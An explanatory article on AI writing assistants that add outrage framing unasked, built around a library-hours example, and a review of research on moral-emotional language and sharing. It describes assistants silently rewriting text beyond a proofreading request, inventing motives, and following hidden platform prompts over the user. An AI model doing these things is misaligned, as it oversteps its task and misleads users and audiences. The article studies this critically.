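# Outrage Framing Suggested by AI Writing Assistants

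## What it means for an assistant to suggest outrage unasked

Outrage framing presents a matter as a moral wrong for which some person or group deserves blame, in words meant to make readers angry. People have long written petitions, headlines and campaign leaflets this way. Many people now write with the help of a drafting assistant, an AI system that writes or edits text for its user to send to other people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) reports that more than a billion people use large language models every week, and that help with writing is among their most common requests. The assistant may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a button on the platform where the text will appear. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) notes that LinkedIn offered such a button for more than two years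 before withdrawing it.

An assistant volunteers outrage when it adds or proposes outrage framing that the user did not ask for. This affects both the user, who will post the text under their own name, and the audience, who took no part in the conversation with the assistant. No published study appears to have measured how often assistants volunteer outrage in ordinary drafting. Existing studies measure related things, such as changes in a draft's emotional words or in the opinion it expresses, and are only partly relevant.

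### Outrage framing and its neighbours

Suppose a resident learns that the council plans to cut the library's Saturday hours, and that the consultation, the period in which the public can comment, closes on 14 March. The resident drafts a post:

> The council plans to cut the library's Saturday hours. The consultation closes on 14 March. If you use the library at weekends, please send in your views before then.

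An outrage version might run:

> Shameful. The council is stealing Saturdays from our children, and it is counting on us not to notice. Don't let these people get away with robbing our library. Make them hear you before the consultation closes on 14 March.

Both versions give the closing date and ask for responses. The outrage version adds a verdict, a culprit and a claim about motive, namely that the council hopes nobody will notice. The resident never said that and may have no evidence for it. The outrage version also leaves out that the plan concerns opening hours. "Shameful" is a typical example of moral-emotional language, which means words that carry both a moral judgement and an emotion. Researchers usually count such words with a word list.

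In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues say that a person expresses moral outrage when they react to what they see as a breach of their own morals with feelings such as anger, disgust and contempt, and with blame or a wish to punish. These components also help to identify outrage framing, though that term covers what a text invites its readers to feel as well as what its writer expresses.

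Plain negative news has none of them. The resident's draft is bad news for anyone who borrows books on a Saturday, but it accuses nobody. Brady and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise outrage, using 26,000 tweets about public controversies, and compared its output with that of a classifier for negative sentiment. The two were only weakly correlated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.11, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical rankings. Showing that an assistant adds negative words is therefore not enough to show that it adds outrage.

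A writer can also express a strong opinion without outrage. "This is a bad plan and the council should drop it, because Saturday is the only day many parents can come" is as firm as the outrage version. It treats the councillors as mistaken and gives them a reason to change their minds.

Outrage framing is harder to judge when the anger is justified. If the council had promised in writing last year to keep the library open on Saturdays, a post that said "They broke their promise, and they owe us an explanation" would count as outrage framing, and it would also be fair. The term describes how a post presents a matter, and whether readers have good reason to be angry depends on the facts. Such anger can also be useful. A team led by two moral psychologists at Penn State reviewed the research and suggested that moral outrage may inspire people to take part in long-term collective action. If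 the resident had written the angry post, an assistant that softened it while proofreading would also be overstepping.

Some established terms are narrower because they require unfairness or calculation. Sobieraj and Berry (2011), in *From Incivility to Outrage*, use "outrage discourse" for efforts to provoke a visceral response by such means as overgeneralisation, sensationalism and misleading claims. This definition would exclude the post about the broken promise. Oxford University Press' *And the Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is…* (2025) defines "rage bait" as online content deliberately designed to elicit anger, typically to increase traffic or engagement. (Engagement here means measured reactions to a text: likes, shares, replies, clicks and views.) The resident has no such design, but could still post something close to rage bait if an assistant supplies the wording.

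Rudeness is also a separate matter, though researchers often measure it because the software is easy to get. A classifier gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1 for rudeness, insult or hostility. One widely used classifier is Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is a probability. According to the documentation quoted on GitHub, a higher score means that a reader is more likely to see the comment as toxic, not that the comment is more severe.

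The outrage version of the library post contains no swearing or slurs, so it might well get a low toxicity score. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of civility in news in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, and found the tool inadequate for judging civility there. Scores can also be too high for harmless text. In an older test, AlgorithmWatch got a 32% probability of toxicity for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman". A toxicity score therefore does not establish or rule out outrage framing.

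### Four requests

Whether an assistant has volunteered outrage depends on what the user asked for. The resident could hand over the neutral draft with any of these instructions:

- (A) "Proofread this."
- (B) "Make this more engaging."
- (C) "Get this shared as widely as possible."
- (D) "Make people furious."

Request A covers spelling, grammar and punctuation. If the assistant adds "shameful" to the post, it has suggested outrage unasked. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models supports this reading. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It gives the example of a user who wants an essay to flow better, where substantive changes to the content would be too liberal. Proofreading is a smaller job than improving the flow, so adding "shameful" would be too liberal as well.

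With D, the user has named the emotion, so an assistant that returns the outrage version is following an instruction rather than suggesting outrage unasked. One can still object that it should not help inflame the town, or that it should not invent a motive for the council. These objections concern what the audience is owed and what is true, so the resident's wishes do not settle them.

B and C are open to dispute because each specifies an effect but leaves the assistant to choose how to achieve it. In everyday English, an engaging post is one that people enjoy reading. If that is the meaning, B calls for a better opening line or a concrete detail, perhaps the Saturday story hour, and outrage would be the assistant's own idea. On a social platform, though, "engaging" can mean "likely to collect reactions", which makes outrage look like a reasonable answer. Content that expresses moral emotions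 attracts more engagement, according to the research review in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026).

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) suggests a partial answer. It describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference. Context can shift the defaults for tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness. By that logic, B might justify a sharper tone, but not the statement that the council is counting on people not to notice, because that is an allegation of fact. Outrage framing tends to mix tone with factual claims, so "it only changed the tone" is often a poor defence of it.

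C makes the better case for outrage, because the resident has asked for as many shares as possible. If angry posts are shared most, an assistant that leaves anger out has arguably failed at the task. But the request doesn't license every means of getting shares, just as asking a taxi driver to reach the station as fast as possible doesn't license jumping red lights. The resident also wants the shares to bring more responses to the consultation and, in the end, a library that opens on Saturdays. Askell and colleagues direct Claude to attend to such final goals as well as to the immediate request. A furious comment thread could reach thousands of people and bring in very few responses.

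Anyone testing assistants should keep these requests separate. Outrage under C is evidence of how a model interprets a request to reach more readers, and testers should not cite it as evidence of what happens when people ask for a proofread.

### Edits, alternatives and advice

An assistant can introduce outrage unasked by silently editing the user's text, offering an alternative or giving advice, and these leave the user with different amounts of control.

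In a silent edit, the assistant returns the "proofread" post with "plans to cut" changed to "is stealing" and does not mention the change. A resident in a hurry may paste it straight into the town's Facebook group. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example, not involving outrage, of an edit that went far beyond a narrow request. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to fix the grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The researchers generally also gave the models an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some rewriting, but the instruction was still to correct surface errors.

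When an assistant offers outrage as an alternative, it leaves the corrected draft intact and either puts another version beside it or asks, "Would you like a punchier version that calls out the council?" The resident can compare the two and refuse, but the choice is not quite free because the new version is usually more polished. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for education, presses an "Improve my post" button and gets back a rousing endorsement. The user finds it more engaging and publishes it, accepting a stronger opinion along with the better prose.

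Advice changes no text. The assistant might correct two commas, then add that posts naming a culprit get more shares and suggest that the resident consider opening with "Shameful". The resident sees the reasoning and has to do the writing. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction for computer code, saying that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked to fix, but should not necessarily fix them. Advice is the most open of the three forms, but its effect may also last longest, because the resident can use it in every later post without the assistant.

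### How an assistant could pick up the habit

A language model is first pretrained on books, websites and scientific papers, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Large models can train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, according to Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*. The text includes angry petitions as well as council notices, and a model that has learned the patterns of both can continue either. A model with pretraining alone is not yet an assistant. It treats a message such as "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?", an example from University of New Mexico teaching material, as a passage to continue.

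Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings. In the ratings stage, according to Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works*, people compare and score the model's outputs, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. People cannot rate every answer, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a rater would give. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

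Suppose raters see two edits of the library post and pick the indignant one slightly more often because it looks as though more work went into it. The reward model would learn this preference, and the assistant could then suggest indignation for drafts that no rater has seen. This is a possible route, but measurement would be needed to show that real raters have this preference. Nobody would have to intend the result. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its published rules.

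Written instructions also steer an assistant while it is in use. A system prompt is text that the company behind a product places ahead of the user's conversation to direct the model's behavior without changing the trained model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates system messages, which come from OpenAI, from developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. Both outrank the user's messages, and users may not know that either exists. A platform could therefore put the instruction "make every post perform as well as possible" behind a button labeled "Proofread". The resident would make request A and receive an answer to request C. The company would have asked for reach, but to the resident the assistant would still have suggested outrage unasked.

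A single line in such instructions can change the slant of a model's output. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the "Explain this post" feature on X, where the chatbot Grok adds context to people's posts. On abortion, the added context supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model. But models do not always follow instructions. When the same researchers used system prompts to tell nine models to preserve the voice and meaning of people's posts, the models still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts.

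The source of the ratings matters as much as the method. The training signal can be user approval, such as a thumbs-up on the edited post, or audience feedback, such as the number of readers who share it. A resident who has to face the councillors at the next meeting might reject the outrage version. A reward model trained only on share counts would have no information about that reluctance, and would give a higher score to whichever version was shared more.

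Hostile reactions also tend to count as successes in audience feedback. In Stanford University's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait*, the communication scholar Angèle Christin explains that creators paid by the view profit as much from negative engagement as from positive. People appear to learn from this feedback. Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that when likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled on one day, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This small effect can build up over time.

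User approval is a weaker safeguard than it might seem. In a trial with 100 participants, Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay thought the result was less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with it as people who had written without one. Users can therefore approve a change that they would have minded on reflection. Approval may also come to match engagement over time, because a user who sees an angrier post get more shares has a reason to approve the next angry draft.

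## Do moral-emotional words make posts spread?

An assistant might tell a user to open with "Shameful" because angry posts get more shares. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from research on moral-emotional language. The usual figure is 20% more sharing for each such word, but later estimates of the average effect are closer to 10 or 15%. The effect varies widely between topics, and it is unclear how much of the extra sharing the words themselves cause.

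### Where the 20% comes from

The figure comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues' *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017). They collected 563,312 tweets on three subjects that divide Americans: gun control (102,328 tweets), same-sex marriage (47,373) and climate change (413,611). They then compared two existing word lists, one of moral words and one of emotional words. They found 329 words only on the moral list, such as "duty", 819 only on the emotional list, such as "fear", and 159 on both, such as "hate", which they called moral-emotional. To check this category, they asked 50 people which of the unlabelled sets of words best combined morality and emotion, and 76% chose the moral-emotional set.

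The researchers counted the words of each kind in every tweet and used a regression to relate the counts to the number of retweets. (A retweet passes someone else's message on to one's own followers.) They chose a negative binomial regression, which suits counts where most values are very small and a few are enormous. In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected retweets) = a + b₁ × moral words + b₂ × emotional words + b₃ × moral-emotional words + controls

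The controls covered the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, each extra moral-emotional word multiplies the expected number of retweets by the same factor, e to the power b₃. This factor is an incidence rate ratio, and a value of 1 means no difference. Brady and colleagues estimated it at 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change, an average of 1.20. Purely moral words made almost no difference on any topic. Purely emotional words made no difference for gun control, but were associated with 15% more retweets for same-sex marriage and 8% more for climate change.

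Each moral-emotional word multiplies a tweet's expected retweets by 1.2, so three words multiply them by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73. This is a 73% increase, compared with 60% if the three 20% increases were added. A tweet with an expected count of 2 would rise to about 3.5. Ten words would give a factor of more than 6, but few tweets have room for ten, so there is little data to support the formula for that many words.

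"Expected" means the average over many similar tweets. In each of the three collections, only 23 to 30% of tweets got any retweets, so the average can rise by 20% because a few tweets do far better while most still get none. Retellings often confuse a higher average with a higher chance of being retweeted. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (Yuan and Chang, 2026), for example, describes the result as a 20% higher probability of a retweet. It also wrongly describes the 2017 work as an experiment.

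The difference matters because the researchers observed words that people had chosen for themselves. On the day of a mass shooting, for example, people writing about guns might use "murder" and "evil" more often, while their followers retweet more of everything about guns. Moral-emotional words and retweets would then increase together even if the words didn't cause any of the retweets. The same could happen if committed campaigners use these words more and have more loyal followers, since a follower count doesn't measure loyalty. Brady and colleagues called for controlled experiments to test their conclusions.

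### Anger, and who does the sharing

The list of moral-emotional words includes "compassion" as well as "kill", so the 20% estimate covers more than outrage. Separate results for positive and negative words depended heavily on the topic. For climate change, each negative word went with 31% more retweets, and positive words made no clear difference. For same-sex marriage, each positive word went with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. Opinion on Twitter about same-sex marriage was mostly favourable at the time, and many people were using the hashtag #lovewins. For gun control, each negative word went with 19% more retweets and each positive word with about 9% more, though the estimate for positive words was borderline.

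An exploratory analysis of particular emotions had similar results. Anger was associated with more retweets for climate change and fewer for same-sex marriage, and disgust had no significant effect. Of the three emotions, only sadness had a consistent pattern, with less sharing on every topic. An assistant that cites the 2017 study as proof that anger spreads therefore overstates its findings. The results fit at least as well with the looser idea that people pass on strong moral feeling when it matches the mood of those already discussing the subject.

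The extra retweets also came more from the author's own political side. The researchers estimated each user's politics from follower networks and counted retweets from each side separately. The effect of a moral-emotional word was 20% larger within the author's side for gun control, which was barely statistically significant, and 34% larger for climate change. The estimate for same-sex marriage was too imprecise to tell. If this carries over to the library post, an angry version might spread mainly among people who already oppose the cut. That could still help remind supporters of a deadline, but it is less useful for persuading undecided people.

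### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) challenged the finding in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. ("Moral contagion" is the 2017 researchers' name for the effect.) Burton and colleagues first reran the original analysis on the 313,002 tweets in the published data files and got the same three ratios. When they left out the controls, the ratio for same-sex marriage fell from 1.17 to 1.08 and was no longer statistically significant. The ratio for climate change fell from 1.24 to 1.15, and the ratio for gun control rose from 1.19 to 1.36. The 2017 paper had reported almost the same results with or without controls.

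They next applied the word lists to six other collections of tweets. For comparison, they ran the same test on "XYZ contagion", a deliberately absurd theory they invented that people share a tweet because it contains the letters X, Y and Z. The table gives the ratio for each extra moral-emotional word and for each extra X, Y or Z, before controlling for the author or for links and media. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

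| Tweets about | Number of tweets | Moral-emotional words | Letters X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 172,697 | 1.15* | 1.08* |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91* | 1.13* |
| The Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28* | 1.12* |
| The 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01* |
| The Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 | 0.89* |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six collections, and the Covid-19 result shrank to 1.01 when the researchers added the 2017 controls. In the #MeToo tweets, these words were associated with less sharing. The absurd theory passed the test in four collections, and the count of letters predicted retweets better than a simple count of moral-emotional words in five of the six.

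The letter Z is unlikely to make people retweet, but in very large collections almost any feature of a text correlates a little with almost any outcome, and with 150,000 tweets a small correlation easily passes a significance test. Tweet length is one possible explanation, because longer tweets contain more of every letter. But Burton and colleagues also ran dozens of versions of the analysis on their three largest collections, with and without controls such as the number of characters, and with and without the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets. The letters' median effect was positive in all three collections. The median effect of moral-emotional words was positive for Covid-19 and the Mueller report and negative for #MeToo, and a researcher could get a positive, negative or null result depending on the collection and version they chose.

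The critique is weaker as evidence that the effect is absent. The Women's March collection is so small that its margin of error, from 0.77 to 1.38, easily includes the original 1.20. The election collection contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could not show how popular tweets differ from ignored ones. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss, because the collection is large and the effect is in the opposite direction. Burton and colleagues accept that moral contagion may well exist, but they object to inferring it from observational data alone.

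Part of the disagreement may come from the word lists. Burton and colleagues found that the lists matched human judgements of moral expression well in #MeToo tweets but poorly in a collection of hate speech, scoring 83% and 52% on a scale where 50% is chance. In a short note on work in progress, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) replaced the lists with a language model and reanalysed all nine collections from the two earlier papers. They found a significant positive effect in seven of the nine, usually much larger than before. For #MeToo, the ratio rose from 0.91 to 1.92.

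The results suggest that word lists miss a good deal of moral content, but the comparison of effect sizes is unreliable. The language model measured moral content in general, while the older figures match the 2017 results for purely moral words on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and the Burton results for moral-emotional words on Covid-19, the Mueller report and #MeToo. The note therefore supports the view that moralised posts spread further, but it doesn't give a better estimate for moral-emotional words or for outrage.

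### Replication and experiments

*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence for the effect. Two members of the 2017 team worked on this replication, so it is not independent. However, the researchers preregistered it, fixing their plan in advance so that they had less room to choose among analyses afterwards. They repeated the original method on 849,266 new messages and found a ratio of 1.15. The effect also appeared when they used the language model GPT-3.5 instead of the word lists. According to *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021), which reported on an early version, the topics were Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the dispute over funding a border wall, the ban on transgender people in the military, the death of George Floyd, and masks during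 the pandemic.

They also pooled all the data they could find, which came from 27 studies by five independent laboratories and covered 4.8 million observations. The combined ratio was 1.12, with a margin of error from 1.06 to 1.19. (FORRT's atlas of replication studies quotes a version of the abstract with 1.13.) This 12% increase per word is a little over half the increase reported in 2017. Three words would multiply sharing by about 1.40 instead of 1.73.

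The margin of error, 6 to 19%, is for the average effect across studies. Even if that average is accurate, the effect for a new topic could fall outside the range, since individual collections have given ratios from 0.89 to 1.28.

The pooled results are good evidence that, across many political topics, posts with more moral-emotional words tend to get more shares. The collections that don't show this pattern look more like variation around a positive average than proof of no effect. But pooling can't show that the words cause the sharing. If newsworthy events produce both strong words and heavy sharing in every collection, the pooled average will contain the same error.

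Experiments can address this question because the researcher decides which version of a message each person sees. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) report in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* that moral-emotional expressions in political messages have a causal effect on people's intention to share them. The preprint describes four preregistered experiments with 1,712 participants. People who identified more strongly with their party were more willing to share such messages. Briefly reminding people of their party had mixed results.

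These experiments are the best evidence that wording contributes to sharing. However, they measured what people said they would share, and saying so in a survey has no consequences. Actual sharing also depends on who sees the post, which the platform's ranking system partly determines. So the experiments support an effect but don't confirm that it is 12 or 20% on a real platform. They also found that sharing these messages changes how others see the sharer, which is separate from how far the messages spread.

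### Naming the other side

Outrage framing usually names a culprit, and that may matter more than the emotional words. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted references to each party, using the names of well-known politicians, the names of everyone in Congress and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing". They then estimated how much more sharing went with each kind of word:

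| Each extra word | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| Naming the opposing political side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Naming the author's own side | no clear effect |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The figure for naming the opposing side averaged 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. The researchers counted mentions of opponents and did not measure attacks, so these results don't show that attacking opponents works nearly seven times as well as using moral-emotional words. One of the most shared posts in their data was a liberal outlet's "BREAKING: PRESIDENT TRUMP HAS BEEN IMPEACHED", which got 82,886 shares. It names a political opponent but contains no insult, and most people probably shared it because it was major news.

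Hostility still seems to be a large part of the explanation. Each word naming the opposing side was associated with about 2.2 times as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, and with more laughing ones. But the data are observational, and as with the tweets about guns, dramatic events can increase both mentions of the opposing side and sharing. The accounts were also unusual, since a member of Congress has a large partisan following, unlike the library's defender.

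The pattern also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at partisan accounts after the attempt on Donald Trump's life on 13 July 2024 and after Joe Biden left the presidential race eight days later. It found that hostility to the other side was ordinarily the strongest predictor of engagement for both parties. Right after each event, expressing solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive. Advice to "name an enemy" would have been poor in those weeks, even for someone who cared only about reach.

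If the library campaigner's assistant replaced "the council" with the name of the party that runs it, the edit would resemble what Rathje and colleagues measured. Their lists didn't include local authorities, so their results don't cover a post that calls the council itself a thief. The 67% figure may therefore not apply to every post that blames somebody.

The number of times a post is shared is also weak evidence of whether its accusation is true. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* cites *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that condemning others' morality increases sharing even when the content is misinformation. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, likewise warns that misinformation exploits outrage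 "at the cost of accuracy". This is a reason for a drafting assistant not to use share counts when checking facts. The invented line about the council "counting on us not to notice" might well help the post spread, but that wouldn't be evidence that the line is true.

### Video, and outside the United States

Most of this research concerns text posted by Americans. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* extends it to 397,897 YouTube videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted in 2024. Its measure is also closer to outrage than a moral-emotional word list is. Native speakers labelled a sample of video titles and thumbnail images for, among other things, whether each one expressed condemnation of someone else's morals. The researchers trained a model on these labels and used it to estimate the probability that each video's title and thumbnail expressed condemnation.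 They then related that probability to views, likes and comments, controlling for channel, video length, month and day of the week.

In Korea, a video that the model rated as certain to be condemning had about 4% more views, 16% more likes and 73% more comments than one it rated as certain not to be. In the United States, the condemning video had nearly twice as many views, more than twice as many likes and roughly three times as many comments. These figures compare the two ends of the scale, so a typical change in wording would make a smaller difference. Praise did worse than condemnation on nearly every measure in both countries.

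Comparing the results for views, likes and comments is informative because commenting takes more effort than watching, but some comments will be objections. The analysis also doesn't control for the subject of the video. In the American data, condemnation was most common in videos about subjects such as Trump's hush-money trial, which might have drawn more views and arguments under any title. In the Korean data, even strong condemnation had only a small effect on views.

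Results from short video and photo platforms are less consistent. Yuan and Chang compared about 2 million TikTok posts with 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 US election campaign. On TikTok, anti-abortion and immigration posts had the highest peaks in views. On Instagram, posts about the economy, which people usually regard as a more practical subject, had the most views on average. The researchers grouped posts by hashtag and measured moral language only in captions, so they missed what people said in the videos. They also did not estimate the effect of an extra moral word. Their results are a reason not to apply a figure from Twitter to another platform.

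### What a careful adviser could tell the user

Suppose the resident asks whether opening with "Shameful" would get the library post more shares. An assistant could fairly answer:

> It might help a little. In studies of political posts, mostly American, posts got around 10 to 15% more shares on average for each word of this kind. The effect varies by topic, with such words sometimes linked to fewer shares, and none of those studies included posts about library hours.

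That range covers the pooled estimate of 12%, the preregistered replication's 15% and the 10% that Rathje and colleagues found. The original 20% is better treated as a high early estimate. If similar posts in the town's Facebook group average ten shares, posts with one moral-emotional word would average about eleven, and posts with three would average between 13 and 15. Two ordinary posts could easily differ by more than that, so the resident could not tell from one post whether the advice had worked.

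The assistant can be fairly confident that moral-emotional words are correlated with sharing in political discussion, since a preregistered replication and pooled data both show the pattern. It should be less confident that the words cause the sharing, although the experiments suggest they do, and less confident still about the size of the effect for any particular post. The assistant would ignore these differences if it told a user that "research shows that outrage gets more shares", or if it quoted the 67% figure for naming political opponents to someone complaining about opening hours.

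All these studies were also limited to counting retweets, reactions, views and comments on the platform, or asking people what they would share. Their figures don't show whether a reader who shares an angry post is more likely to answer the library consultation.

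## What outrage gains and costs the person who posts it

The library campaigner wants replies to the council's consultation, so shares only matter if they lead to replies. The largest study to compare sharing with action looked at online petitions and found that outrage was associated with more shares but not more signatures. People on the poster's own side also see an outraged poster as more committed, while people on the other side see them as less worth talking to. People still learn to post angrily, partly because they can easily see likes but not these other effects.

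### Petitions that spread without gaining signatures

In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) studied petitions on Change.org, a site where anyone can start one. They searched X for English-language posts from the first five months of 2023 that linked to the site. They found links to 24,785 petitions and recorded each petition's number of signatures. They then collected all the posts they could find that linked to any of these petitions, 1,286,442 in total, going back to 2006.

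They scored the posts for outrage with the classifier from Brady and colleagues, and also measured three other kinds of language. Agentic language urges or describes action towards a goal, as in "Vote leave". Group-identity language uses words such as "we" and "us", and prosocial language uses words such as "generous".

The researchers combined the scores of all the posts that linked to a petition, then used regressions to relate each kind of language to the petition's likes, reposts and signatures. The table gives the results as ratios, where 1.10 means that a petition had 10% more likes, reposts or signatures if its posts scored one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher on that kind of language. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

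| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 1.07* | 1.10* | 1.00 |
| Agentic | 0.99 | 0.97* | 1.12* |
| Group identity | 1.01 | 1.03* | 1.10* |
| Prosocial | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16* |

The margin of error for the link between outrage and signatures runs from 0.97 to 1.04, so a large average difference in either direction is unlikely. The other three kinds of language were associated with almost no increase in likes and reposts, but each was associated with at least 10% more signatures.

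Outrage wasn't associated with more signatures overall, which is odd because petitions with more reposts did get more signatures. Leach and colleagues therefore split the association between outrage and signatures into two parts. Outrage was associated with about 3% more signatures through extra reposts, but with about 2% fewer when reposts were held constant, so the two parts nearly cancelled out.

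The second figure doesn't prove that outrage puts signers off. If a calm petition gets as many reposts as an outraged one, something else must have helped it spread, perhaps a famous supporter or a popular cause, which could also bring in signatures. In an interview with Dolan (2025) in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, Leach offered another explanation, that condemning an injustice may be so satisfying that people feel less need to do more. That might explain why the people who post don't sign, but it is less clear why it would stop their readers.

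The signature counts are also an imprecise measure of what a post achieved, because they include people who reached the petition by email or another website and never saw a post on X. Including them would tend to hide the effects of any wording, though associations still appeared for the other three kinds of language. The researchers did not preregister the study, and it covers only one platform. Their main results barely changed when they controlled for the petitions' text, which makes it less likely that the results arose because outraged posts linked to a different sort of petition.

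Replying to a consultation usually takes more effort than signing a petition, since the reader has to find the form and write something. If the petition results carry over, a somewhat angrier library post might get eleven shares instead of ten and no more replies to the consultation. An assistant might do better to suggest "Let's tell the council why we need Saturdays. Reply by 14 March." This makes no claim about the council's motives, and it uses group language and a call to action, which were both associated with more signatures, though that evidence is also correlational.

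Tone may matter less than whether the resident asks at all. In *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops*, Baron, Foos and colleagues report a large field experiment in which campaign emails got supporters to pressure legislators. The greatest effect came from sending the email, not necessarily from what it said. For the resident, a second post the day before the deadline could achieve more than an angrier first post.

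### When anger moves people to act

Other research gives outrage a larger role in getting people to act. According to *Missing in (Collective) Action*, psychologists' models of protest emphasise anger at perceived injustice, identification with a group, and belief that the group can succeed. In one study from the review that Penn State described, women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. Those who became angry were more likely to say they would join collective action for equal pay, and more likely to take part in political action later.

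There is also some evidence from real campaigns. The University of Michigan paper *Negative sentiment in environmental advocacy emails boosts engagement* analyzes emails from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity. People opened the negative emails more often than the positive ones and were more likely to click on their links. Clicking a link is a step closer to acting than liking a post. But a negative email about a heatwave may blame nobody, so this is weak evidence that outrage increases engagement.

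These findings are compatible with the equal-pay petition study. The women in that study felt angry about something they had learned, whereas Leach and colleagues measured how angry the wording of a post was. A plainly worded fact can make readers furious even when a post full of words like "shameful" does not. If the council has broken a written promise, the resident can quote it and let readers react. If the council has only proposed a cut, angry wording has to produce the anger by itself, and the research on protest provides little evidence about whether that works.

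Outrage may also suit some aims better than others. Leach and colleagues point to #MeToo, which spread through social networks and made people aware of how common sexual abuse was. In the library example, 10% more reposts would help if hardly anyone in town had heard about the hours, but not if everyone had heard and few had replied. Leach told Dolan that readers should not conclude that outrage lacks value, because condemning behaviour "in the strongest terms" is often right.

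### How the poster comes across

Readers also use a post to judge the person who wrote it. The published version of Brady and Van Bavel's research reports five experiments, with 2,498 participants, on how people judge partisans who share political messages with moral-emotional language. Members of the sharers' own party saw them as more strongly committed to it, while members of the other party saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to.

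This trade-off could suit someone who wants standing among fellow campaigners, but it is worse for the resident, who needs the councillors to listen. However, the experiments were about American party politics, and a town may not divide as clearly over library hours.

Opponents also tend to misread why people post in anger. *Biased Motive Inferences of Online Outrage Undermine Cross-Partisan Conversations* reports three studies with 1,897 participants. People usually said that they and their own side expressed outrage to raise awareness or inspire action. Their political opponents tended to think the purpose was to shame or to troll, and people who thought so were less willing to talk to the person who posted. In a fourth study, with 720 participants, the researchers changed these assumptions, and participants became more willing to talk. A sentence explaining what the resident wants from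 the council might therefore make opponents somewhat more willing to talk, though the researchers did not test that.

Readers can also overestimate a poster's anger. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared what people who tweeted said they felt with what readers thought they felt. *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023) describes the method. The researchers used software to find new tweets about American politics, some outraged and some not, then messaged each poster within about 15 minutes to ask what they had been feeling. Later, politically partisan readers each rated 30 of the tweets. Across three rounds, with 333 posters and 650 readers, the readers inferred more outrage than the posters had reported, but they didn't overestimate happiness in the same way.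 Readers who spent more time on social media learning about politics overestimated outrage more.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in the original paper's three surveys, but still reproduced all the reported effects after correcting it.

Brady told Dolan that the surveys could not fully separate whether authors write more angrily than they feel or readers see anger that isn't there. Either way, the poster seems angrier than they are. The surveyed authors presumably chose their own words, and a drafting assistant could widen the gap. A mildly annoyed resident who accepts the suggested wording "stealing Saturdays from our children" expresses more anger than they feel, and readers may perceive even more.

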